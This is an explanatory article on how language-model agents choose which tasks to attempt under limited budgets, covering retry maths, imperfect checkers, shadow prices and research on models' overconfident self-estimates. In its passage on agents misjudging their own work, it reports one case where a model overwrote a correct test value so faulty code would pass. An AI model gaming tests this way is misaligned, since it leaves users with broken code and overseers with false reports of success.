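# How language-model agents choose which tasks to attempt when their budget is limited

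## What an agent decides when its attempts are limited

Language-model agents often have more tasks than their budget will cover. For example, a coding agent might have $30 to spend on twelve open issues in a software project, such as bug reports and small feature requests. A full attempt at one issue costs about $5, so the agent can afford about six. Some of the issues are easy for this agent and others are beyond its ability, but it isn't told which are which. Because money spent on one issue leaves less for the rest, the agent has to decide where to start, how long to continue with an issue that is going badly, and which issues to skip.

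### Agents, attempts and budgets

A language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the software developer Willison (2025) put it in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. The model writes a request to run a command, open a file or search the web. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The loop continues until it meets a stopping condition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It also reports that software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls on the company's public interface for developers, which probably helps explain why so many experiments use coding tasks.

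An attempt is one try at a task, and it ends when the agent submits an answer or gives up. Within an attempt, the agent may take hundreds of steps, run tests, and throw away a draft and write another. A second attempt starts over. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks for agents that operate a computer, each attempt began from a fresh workspace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 29 game-development tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three.

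The simplest budget is a number of attempts. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot worked roughly this way from July 2025, when GitHub began charging one "premium request" per coding-agent session, however complex the task, and metered only the running time separately (GitHub, 2025). In June 2026 the company switched to credits, explaining that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same (GitHub, 2026). A credit is worth one cent, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*, and the price of a session now depends on the model and on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. An agent with six requests left can ignore how long an issue will take, but an agent with $30 in credits should consider it, because one long and hopeless session can use up the money for several short ones.

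Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, treat output tokens as the natural unit of effort because time, computation and money all rise roughly in proportion to them. But systems count tokens differently, so a budget of 64,000 tokens allows different amounts of work depending on the rule. *TRIAGE* counts only the output a model produces while solving tasks. Copilot bills for input, output and stored text that the model reuses. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes a count that covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text, each counted once even if the developer's program resends the whole conversation at every turn.

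Other budgets limit the number of actions. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts each tool action that does problem-solving computation, but not routine file operations. Some systems impose several limits together. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, caps tokens, clock time and tool calls, but checks these limits only between steps, so one long call can exceed them. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the internal budget, which an agent uses up by computing, from the external budget, which covers the resources its actions commit in the world. In its simulated warehouse, the external budget consists of dollars, weeks and storage space.

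An agent's choices also depend on whether the limit is firm and whether the agent can see it. Anthropic's task budgets are advisory. The model sees a running countdown and may overshoot slightly to finish an action, while a separate setting cuts off each response at a fixed length. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) uses prompts that update the agent after every tenth of its allowance and tell it to finish when little is left. Seeing the budget can change what an agent attempts. Anthropic warns that a model may decline to start, shrink the task or stop early if its budget is plainly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, so a refusal under these conditions is weak evidence of how the agent rates its own ability.

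### Choosing, ordering, committing and stopping

The agent needs to judge, for each of the twelve issues, whether it can solve it and how much of its budget an attempt will use. It relies on those judgments to decide which issues to try, in what order, how much to commit to each, and when to stop.

Order matters because the budget may run out before the agent reaches the end of its list. Under the scoring rules of *TRIAGE*, execution ends at the first problem that needs more tokens than remain, so a large problem near the top can prevent the agent from attempting several smaller ones below it. The amount committed to each problem also matters, because committing too little may achieve nothing. In the stricter version of those rules, a model that sets aside fewer tokens than a problem needed earns no points for it and still loses the tokens.

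An agent can make these choices before it starts or revise them as it works. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta study choices made in advance. They give the model all the problems and the budget, and it must commit to an ordered list with a token allowance for each problem before trying any. They do this mainly to isolate planning, because once the model gets feedback, a good score could reflect either good foresight or quick correction. Deployed systems also make advance commitments. A research agent may send out a batch of sub-agents and wait for all of them to return. The coding agent SWE-agent works under a preset cost limit for each issue and automatically submits whatever edits exist once it passes the limit.

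While working, an agent learns things it could not have known when planning, such as that a bug is in three files instead of one. Lin and colleagues measure judgment at this stage by recording a complete run and replaying it to the same model turn by turn. At each turn, the model gives a range for the budget it still needs or declares the task impossible. How well a model judged at the first turn was a poor guide to how well it judged later, so a test of planning cannot replace a test of persistence. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for telling feasible from impossible tasks was 21.9 points higher over all turns than at the first turn, while Qwen3-235B's score on a search task was 9.3 points lower.

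### Whether the agent can recognise a success

If an agent has failed at an issue and has budget left, trying again is of little use unless the agent, or a tool it can consult, will recognise a correct answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes perfect checkers from imperfect ones. A program that verifies formal mathematical proofs never passes a wrong proof, so an agent can keep trying until one passes. Unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as intended) and language models acting as judges can pass wrong answers, and more attempts make it more likely that they will.

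Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product: the probability that at least one attempt is correct, times the probability that the checker selects a correct one if there is one. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *τ* the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the agent submits an accepted answer, either the first or one picked at random, its chance of success with up to *N* attempts is

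*S*(*N*) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

If an agent solves a task 30% of the time and its checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the agent succeeds with probability 27% in one attempt and 61% in five. More attempts can't raise this above about 66%, the share of accepted answers that are correct (*a*/*s*). With a perfect checker, the probability would be 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten.

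The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be large. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Iyengar shows that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer in at least one sample for 98% of problems, but a majority vote among the samples picked the right answer for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had earlier found the same pattern: voting and learned scoring models stopped improving before 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising past 95%. Retrying is even less worthwhile if wrong submissions do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten even when computation was free, and could be zero when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one.

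Those were weak models by present standards, but current agents still misjudge their own work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop 73 software features in successive stages without outside test results. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines engineering programs that failed the benchmark's checks. In 28.5% of them, the agent's code shared an error or an untested assumption with the calculation the agent used as a reference. In one case, Kimi K3 had the correct expected value in its test, but replaced it with a calculation that matched the program's faulty output, and the program passed. The unchanged program then failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

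After a false pass, an agent moves on from an issue it has not solved and does not consider a retry, because the work appears finished. A false alarm makes the agent spend more of its limited budget on an issue it has already solved.

### Solve probability and self-estimates

Solve probability is the chance that a given agent solves a given task in one attempt under stated conditions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as expected accuracy, the share of correct answers the model would produce if it answered the same question infinitely many times. The definition includes the conditions because a different model, toolset or token limit can change the probability.

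Repeated attempts at a task give a rough estimate of an agent's chance of solving it. Of the 29 game tasks in *CUA-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra solved ten in all three attempts, eight in one or two, and eleven in none. Retries could help mainly on the eight. An average success rate hides these differences between tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, and if every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from each problem's measured rate that ten attempts would solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

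Solve probability differs from confidence in a finished answer. If an agent solves a task half the time, the ideal estimate before it starts is 50%. Once it has written an answer, the ideal confidence is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Yang and colleagues compared the two as guides for dividing a fixed number of samples among questions. Using exact solve probabilities led to more solved questions than knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was correct. The result of one sample is only weak evidence of how often the agent would solve the question.

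A self-estimate is an agent's own reported probability of solving a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at a programming task, and separately had them do it. A reasoning model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before it states its chances. To get estimates that preceded the work, the researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero for the short tasks.

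Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of an agent's self-estimates. Calibration is how closely the estimates match success rates. A well-calibrated agent solves about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. Discrimination is how reliably the agent gives higher estimates to tasks it will solve than to tasks it won't. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher self-estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

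Consider two agents that each face ten tasks and solve five of them.

| | Self-estimate on the five solved tasks | Self-estimate on the five unsolved tasks | Average self-estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% | 85% | 90% | 1.0 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its self-estimates are no use for choosing a task. Agent B ranks every solved task above every unsolved one but is badly overconfident. Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average self-estimate minus the success rate, and for Agent B this difference is 40 percentage points.

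Which fault does more harm depends on the decision. If the budget covers exactly five equally priced tasks, Agent B takes its top five and solves them all, while Agent A picks blindly and can expect to solve two or three. If the budget covers all ten, but each success earns a dollar and each failure loses one, Agent B trusts its 85% confidence, attempts everything and breaks even. Its ranking was good enough to earn five dollars, but its confidence was too high for it to know where to stop.

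An agent can have a low AUROC even if it knows its own abilities well. If Agent A really had a 50% chance of success on each of the ten tasks, then 50% would be the best possible estimate for every task, and no agent could have known beforehand which five would succeed.

### Why separate budgets hide the choice

Most agent benchmarks give each task its own budget. Wang and colleagues built *R³-Bench* around the objection that this lets a model use each task's full budget without considering the other tasks. Giving up early has no benefit, because the model cannot use the remaining budget on another task.

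Suppose two agents can solve the same six of the dozen issues, at $5 each. On the other six, one agent recognizes after spending $1 that it is getting nowhere and quits, while the other continues until it has spent $5. Both score six out of twelve on a benchmark that allows $5 per issue. But if each agent has $30 to share across all twelve issues, and solvable and unsolvable issues alternate, starting with a solvable one, the agent that quits early solves five before the money runs out and the other solves three.

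Reporting costs beside scores helps distinguish tasks an agent dropped from tasks it tried and failed. In *GateTruth*, Llama 4 Maverick met none of eight objectives at almost no cost, which suggests it dropped the tasks early. Whether that was a good choice cannot be judged from these figures, because the model had nothing else to spend the budget on.

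## What the best allocation looks like, and the two ways to miss it

Whether an agent attempts too much or too little depends on the best possible use of the same budget. That best use depends on whether the agent may retry a task and on what it learns as it works. The simplest case allows one attempt per task.

### One attempt per task

Suppose attempting a task uses an amount *c* of the agent's budget and has probability *p* of earning a value *v*. The agent's best choice is the set of tasks with the highest total expected value (the sum of *p* × *v*) among all the sets that fit within the budget. This is the knapsack problem, named after the problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items.

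If all tasks have the same cost and value, the agent should attempt the tasks it is most likely to solve until the budget runs out. If costs differ, a good rule of thumb is to rank tasks by expected value per unit of cost, *pv*/*c*, and work down the list. For example, if two issues are equally valuable, a $2 issue with a 50% chance of success (0.25 expected solutions per dollar) ranks above a $5 issue with an 80% chance (0.16 per dollar).

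The rule can fail because the agent can't attempt a fraction of a task. Suppose it has $10. Issue A costs $6 and has a 90% chance of success, while issues B and C cost $5 each and have a 70% chance. Issue A ranks first, at 0.15 expected solutions per dollar against 0.14. But after paying for A, the agent has only $4 left, which is too little for B or C, so it can expect to solve 0.9 issues. Skipping A and attempting B and C would give 1.4. The rule never loses more than the expected value of the first task that doesn't fit, so the loss matters little if the budget covers dozens of attempts and a great deal if it covers one or two. Short lists don't need the rule, because a program can quickly check every possible set of issues, and twelve issues form only 4,096 sets.

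In practice the agent doesn't know exactly how much of its budget an attempt will use until it has made it. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies items with known values and random sizes, and compares choosing each item based on the space left with fixing the whole list in advance. If an overflow loses only the last item, choosing as you go can yield about 1.37 times the expected value of the best fixed list, and never more than 4 times. If an overflow forfeits everything, as when a drone's battery dies before it brings its samples home, the ratio can reach about 2 and never exceeds 8.47. In this harsher version, checking the remaining space just once can raise the expected value by up to 69%. A coding agent that loses only its unfinished issue when the money runs out is in the milder situation, but it still has reason to check its remaining budget before choosing the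 next issue.

### Retries planned in advance

Now let every attempt cost the same, and let the agent attempt a task more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The *k*-th attempt therefore adds

*p*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1),

which is the chance that all the earlier attempts fail and this one succeeds. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, used this calculation to divide samples among questions put to a language model. Each further attempt at a task adds less than the one before, so the agent can find the best split by giving out attempts one at a time, always to the task where the next one adds most. Damani and colleagues point out that this greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach the optimum.

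Suppose an agent must divide ten attempts among five equally valuable tasks before it starts. The tasks have solve probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 2%.

| Plan | Attempts at 90% | At 60% | At 30% | At 10% | At 2% | Expected tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.79 |
| Even split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.57 |
| Extra attempts to the two hardest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.20 |
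| Only the two safest | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The first attempt at the 90% task adds 0.9, but a second adds only 0.09, because the first has probably succeeded already. The 30% task repays persistence better: its four attempts add 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10. A first attempt at the 2% task would add 0.02, less than any of the ten attempts in the best split. (The second attempt at the 10% task also adds 0.09, so moving it to the 90% task would do equally well.)

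The best split therefore gives most attempts to a task of middling difficulty, fewer to the easiest one and none to the hardest. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) calls this pattern an inverted U and traces it to older work on searching for lost objects, where a searcher must divide effort among places. How hard a task must be before it gets no attempts depends on the budget. In the example, the 2% task gets its first attempt only when the budget reaches 31 attempts, and by then the 10% task is receiving more attempts than any other.

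Many published methods do the opposite and give the hardest questions the most attempts. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among questions and found at least 13 that do this with repeated attempts and make no allowance for hopeless questions. Bae also replayed stored answers, at an average of 16 attempts per problem, to compare several such rules with an oracle. Both the rules and the oracle knew every problem's solve probability. On grade-school mathematics, which Llama-3-8B solves 77% of the time, the best rule achieved 93% of the oracle's gain over an even split. On competition problems that the much weaker Pythia-1.4B solves 1.3% of the time, the best rule did no better than an even split, although the oracle's gain was larger there (8.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 on grade-school mathematics).

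The pattern should carry over from these small, old models to stronger ones, because it depends on the budget and the success rate together. Bae multiplied the average number of attempts per problem by the average solve probability. The best rule captured at least half of the available gain where this product was 4 or more, but at most 13% where it was 1.5 or less. An agent with six attempts for twelve issues has half an attempt per issue. Its product can't exceed 0.5 however capable it is, so it shouldn't save up attempts for the hardest issues.

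All this assumes that the agent knows its solve probabilities, and small errors near zero can waste many attempts. Suppose an agent gives an impossible task a 1% chance of success per attempt. It will calculate that the first attempt adds 0.01 to the probability of solving the task and that the fifty-first still adds 0.006, about as much as a sixth attempt adds at the 60% task. The agent can therefore spend much of a large budget on tasks it will never solve. Damani and colleagues saw this with a 15-billion-parameter coding model that could not solve half of the contest problems in their test. At large budgets, their method did worse than an even split. A variant avoided this by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving every problem in a group the same number of attempts.

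### Retries with feedback

A plan fixed in advance wastes attempts on tasks that are already solved. If the agent learns the result of each attempt immediately, it can stop attempting a task once it succeeds and use the remaining attempts on other tasks. If the agent knows its probability of success on each task and every attempt uses the same amount of the budget, it should always attempt the unsolved task it is most likely to solve.

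For the five tasks above, this raises the expected number solved from 2.79 to about 3.27 with the same ten attempts. A task with success probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the three easiest need about 1.1, 1.7 and 3.3, or roughly six in total. That usually leaves about four for the 10% task. The agent has a 92% chance of solving all three easiest tasks, compared with 64% under the best fixed split.

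Order now matters a great deal. An agent that works through the same list from hardest to easiest, staying on each task until it is solved, solves about 0.32 tasks on average instead of 3.27, because it usually spends all ten attempts on the 2% task.

These figures are for a reliable checker. Bae shows that with an imperfect one, the agent should still attempt tasks in order of solve probability, provided the checker errs at the same rates on every task. But a good order helps less, because the agent drops an unsolved task whenever the checker accepts a wrong answer. On four sets of hard problems, the advantage of an informed order over taking unsolved problems in rotation fell by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost vanished at 5%.

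### What a failure reveals

So far, the agent has learned nothing from a failed attempt, because a task with a known 30% chance of success still has a 30% chance after ten failures. Usually, though, the agent is unsure what kind of task it faces. Suppose an issue is equally likely to be impossible for this agent or solvable with probability 60% per attempt. The first attempt then has a chance of success of half of 60%, or 30%.

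If that attempt fails, the probability that the issue is solvable falls from 50% to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. This follows from Bayes' rule, because an attempt always fails on an impossible issue and fails 40% of the time on a solvable one. The second attempt then has a 17% chance of success, and if it also fails, the third has an 8% chance.

Suppose another issue has a known 25% chance of success. The agent should start with the uncertain issue, because its estimated chance is 30%, and switch after one failure, because the estimate then falls to 17%. Continuing on the basis of the original 30% estimate would be a mistake. It would also be wrong to conclude from the switch that the agent should never have tried the uncertain issue.

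Two tasks with the same self-estimate can therefore deserve different numbers of attempts, because even a well-calibrated estimate doesn't tell the agent how much to lower it after each failure. If a task has a steady 30% chance of success per attempt, the agent has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. For the uncertain issue, the figure is 42%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

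Real results show the same decline. In *CUA-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the game tasks it had not yet solved fell from 38% on the first attempt to 33% on the second and 8% on the third. The last figure comes from only 12 tasks, but we would expect the rate to fall as the easier tasks are solved and the impossible ones remain.

Because a failure can only lower a task's odds of success, the agent gains nothing from an attempt made purely to explore. Exploring can help when choosing among slot machines, since a machine that pays out becomes more attractive, but here a success ends the task. Under these assumptions, Bae notes, the best policy is to attempt whichever task currently has the highest chance of success. If the agent has no information that distinguishes one task from another, this means taking them in rotation, with one attempt at each, then a second at each unsolved one,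 and so on.

The argument applies only when each attempt starts afresh. A coding agent that keeps notes may learn from a failed attempt which file contains the bug, which may make its next attempt more likely to succeed. Bae's analysis does not cover such cases. For agents that learn from failure, the useful question is whether the last attempt revealed something that changes the next one.

### Many short attempts or one long one

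An agent can also choose the size of its attempts. It might ask the model for a complete solution many times over, or pay for one long run in which the model tests and repairs its work. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, published in May, derive a measure for this choice when there is a single task and a fixed budget *C*. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the budget buys *C*/*c* attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The agent makes this as small as possible by choosing the kind of attempt with the highest value of

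−ln(1 − *p*)/*c*.

The proof treats the choice as a knapsack problem with unlimited copies of each item and assumes the budget is large enough that leftover money does not matter.

Suppose a short attempt costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a long run costs $4 and succeeds 60% of the time. The measure is 0.36 for the short attempt and 0.23 for the long run. With $4, the agent can make four short attempts, with a 76% chance of at least one success, or one long run, with a 60% chance. Although the long run is twice as likely to succeed as a single short attempt, it would have to succeed at least 76% of the time to justify its price.

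The plain ratio *p*/*c* gives the same answer here, but the two measures can disagree when success rates are high. If the long run instead cost $3.50 and succeeded 90% of the time, *p*/*c* would be higher for the short attempt (0.30 against 0.26). But with $7 to spend on one task, seven short attempts would succeed with probability 92% and two long runs with probability 99%. The logarithmic measure correctly ranks the long runs higher. If the agent has a long list of similar tasks, *p*/*c* is the right measure, because money saved by an early success can be spent on the next task. Short attempts then cost an average of $3.33 per solved task, and long runs $3.89. The best way to work on an issue can therefore depend on whether other issues share its budget.

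Dong and Shigida tested which kind of attempt gave better results for the money, using 216 problems from three difficulty divisions of the programming-contest site Codeforces. They ran three models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a limit of $2 per problem and, in a separate comparison, 50 model calls. One strategy made repeated independent calls, each producing a full solution. Another gave the whole $2 to a single run of SWE-agent, which could write, run and debug code in a terminal. The third split the $2 among three separate SWE-agent runs.

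Independent calls solved more problems than either agent strategy at every level of spending, for each model and division. They also did better per model call, so high prices per call don't fully explain the gap. Agents did worse partly because each call in a run carries the history of the earlier ones, which makes long runs steadily more expensive. On an easier problem, which Claude Sonnet 4 solved in just under 30% of single calls, the cost of an agent run grew roughly with the square of the number of calls, and the chance of success didn't grow fast enough to make up for it. Dong and Shigida also had GPT-4.1 classify the weaknesses in failed runs. It attributed 19.3% to inefficient algorithms and 7.4% to cycling through small changes to the same wrong approach.

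The agents had little choice about persisting, because their instructions said, in capital letters, that they could not give up before the judge accepted a solution. The experiment is good evidence that long runs were a poor use of the budget on these problems, but it can't show that the agents would have continued if they had been free to stop. It also used a single agent framework and self-contained puzzles. An issue in a large software project may require the agent to find and read files before it can write anything useful, and a single call without tools would then have almost no chance of solving it.

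The models are also dated. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra now get full marks on the olympiad programming problems Vals AI tested. At such success rates, the first attempt nearly always works, so the best choice is the cheapest adequate attempt. The measure still applies, but it needs the success rates and prices of current models.

### When failure has a penalty

A failed attempt may do more than use up budget. A wrong patch can break a product, and some tests deduct points for wrong answers. If a success gains *G* and a failure loses *L*, an attempt has an expected value of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive only if

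*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If a success earns one point and a failure loses one, the threshold is 50%. Of the five tasks in the earlier example, only the 90% and 60% tasks are then worth attempting. Once the agent has solved them, it should stop, even if it has budget left. Retrying the 30% task doesn't help, because each attempt loses 0.4 points on average. Stroebl and colleagues' finding that the best number of attempts can be zero follows the same logic.

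*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes building this threshold into tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, and each wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering beats "I don't know" exactly when the chance of being right is above 90%. Some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, already deduct marks for errors, but most tests of language models don't. Nine of the ten benchmarks the paper lists, including the software benchmark SWE-bench, give no credit for abstaining, which makes the threshold zero, so a model scores best by always guessing.

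A model that is told the threshold may not act on it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train models on thresholds given in the prompt did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. Even a model that follows the threshold perfectly may look timid or reckless to someone who assumes a different penalty. The formula also assumes that the agent cares only about expected points. An agent that declines a gamble above the threshold may be risk-averse, or it may underestimate its chances.

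### The value of one more unit of budget

Under a shared budget, an attempt has a cost even if nobody penalises failure, because it uses money that another task could have used. Economists call the value of one more unit of budget the shadow price. In the five-task example with ten attempts fixed in advance, an eleventh attempt would add 0.09 solved tasks, so the shadow price is 0.09. With thirty attempts, it is 0.02. To split the budget best, the agent keeps adding attempts to each task as long as the next one is worth at least the shadow price.

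The same idea works for money. Suppose the agent can afford six of its twelve issues, and the best one it has to leave out costs $5 and has a 50% chance of success. Another $5 would bring half a solved issue, so each dollar is worth 0.1 issues. Writing *λ* for this price, an attempt is worth making if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *λc*, or equivalently *p* > (*L* + *λc*)/(*G* + *L*).

The threshold probability of success is 50% for a $5 attempt that gains one issue if it succeeds and carries no penalty if it fails. It rises to 75% if a failure does as much harm as a success does good.

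The price also helps the agent decide whether to continue or stop. Suppose the agent has spent $4 on an issue and estimates a 30% chance of finishing it. If finishing takes another $1, the expected return is 0.3 issues per dollar, well above the price, so the agent should continue. If it takes another $4, the expected return is 0.075 issues per dollar, below the price, so the agent should stop. The $4 already spent doesn't affect either decision.

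However, an agent can be misled if it considers only the gain from its next few tokens. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present CLEAR, a method that uses a shadow price to set token limits. They sampled solutions of different lengths from the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Short solutions consistently failed. Beyond a certain length, which depended on the problem, the success rate rose sharply and then levelled off or declined. An agent that looked only at its next hundred tokens would see no benefit and would quit just before its chance of success rose. It should compare the expected gain from the whole remaining run with what the tokens for that run could gain on other tasks. Some tasks fail this test at every length, and CLEAR gives them no tokens.

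The value of saving money for later issues changes as the agent works. If the first few issues cost more than planned, each remaining dollar matters more and the agent should be choosier. If only one unsolved issue is left and unspent money has no other use, saving it has no value, so even a 5% chance of success is worth an attempt unless failure does harm. The same attempt may have been a mistake earlier, when the money could have gone to more promising issues.

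An agent over-attempts when it spends budget on a task that returns less than the best other use of that budget, including saving it. It under-attempts when it skips or abandons a task that would have returned more than the agent's actual use of the budget. The two worst plans in the table make both errors. The plan that sends extra attempts to the hardest tasks spends three on the 2% task, which add about 0.02 each, while a second attempt at the 60% task would have added 0.24. The plan that keeps to the two safest tasks also over-attempts, since its seventh attempt at the 60% task adds 0.002, while a first attempt at the 30% task would have added 0.3. The two errors occur together unless the agent leaves some budget unspent or should have done so.

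Feedback makes excess caution easier to see. An agent that attempts only the two safest tasks and stops once they are solved uses about three of its ten attempts on average, leaving about seven unused. An agent that uses all ten attempts on the 2% task has none left over, so its budget use looks the same as that of an agent that used ten attempts well.

An observer who knows more than the agent did can also mistake a sensible attempt for an error. If the uncertain issue described earlier was in fact impossible, an oracle that knew this would never have attempted it. The agent was still right to make the first attempt, because it had good reason to put its chance of success at 30%. Part of any gap between an agent and such an oracle comes from the agent's missing information, and only the rest reflects bad choices.

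## Whether models know their chance of solving a task

The rules for dividing a budget assume that the agent knows its probability of solving each task. In practice, the agent has to estimate these probabilities, often from little more than a task description and a look at the files. In most experiments up to late 2026, models' estimates were too high and ranked tasks only somewhat better than chance. Both findings have exceptions, and how much each error matters depends on the decision the agent faces.

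### From trivia questions to software tasks

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished two probabilities a model might estimate. P(True) is the probability that an answer it has already written is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that it will answer a question correctly, judged before it writes anything. P(IK) is an early version of the estimate an agent with a limited budget needs when choosing tasks.

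"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes an experiment in which a model with 52 billion parameters answered each of many trivia questions 30 times. An extra output of the network was then trained to predict the share of correct answers. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Without training on other kinds of task, AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on story completion. Calibration was often poor on unfamiliar tasks, mostly because the predictions were too low.

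The predictions rose when the prompt included useful information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, P(IK) was 18% with the question alone and 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article containing the answer.

Later researchers often asked the model for a percentage, which also works with commercial models whose internals are closed. They also moved from questions to agent tasks, where success depends on a long series of steps the model hasn't yet taken. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call an agent's estimate of its chance of success P(IS), the "probability that I succeed".

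### Estimates before an attempt

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues tested self-estimates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The experiment covered Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5.

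Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. In a related experiment, the models remained overconfident even after seeing their own failures on earlier tasks. More capable models were not generally better at judging their chances. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to rise as general capability increased, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

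A model's overconfidence can fall because it solves more tasks, even if its self-knowledge hasn't improved. A model that gives every task an 80% chance is overconfident by 40 points if it solves 40% of them, but by only 10 points if it solves 70%. Part of the Claude trend may therefore come from higher success rates. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improved self-knowledge, because a model that gives every task the same estimate has an AUROC of 0.5 however many tasks it solves.

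The main limitation is that the researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before rating it. Deployed agents can usually think before they choose, so their estimates may differ. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) instead uses a prompt that forbids gpt-oss-120b from solving the problem or computing intermediate steps, and limits its response to 256 tokens.

Barkan and colleagues also had no human baseline, which would have been expensive for long coding tasks. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on simpler tasks. In one study, participants played a game like Pictionary. They forecast how many of 20 sketches they would identify, made their guesses, and then estimated how many they had got right.

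| Average number of sketches, out of 20 | Forecast | Identified | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Individual forecasts were further off than these averages suggest, because high and low errors cancel out. ChatGPT's forecasts missed its actual score by 1.5 sketches on average, while people's missed theirs by about 3. In estimates made after the game, ChatGPT's average error rose to 3.7 and people's fell to 2.4. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch on average but afterwards estimated its score at more than 14.

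Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident on a trivia test with 22 questions, forecasting 14.1 correct answers and giving 16.2. People had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones on this test. Their confidence after each answer had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.65 for Sonnet 3.5. On the sketches, people reached 0.79 and ChatGPT-4 reached 0.76. People can therefore have weak self-knowledge too, although these AUROC values describe confidence in finished answers, and neither task is much like software work.

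Kaddour and colleagues tested stronger models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. Before any attempt, an evaluator built on the same model as the coding agent read the task and explored the code, but could not edit or run anything. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 70% on average and solved 35% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 64% and solved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro estimated 99% and solved 22%. The evaluators could investigate before answering, so a lack of time to think cannot fully explain overconfidence.

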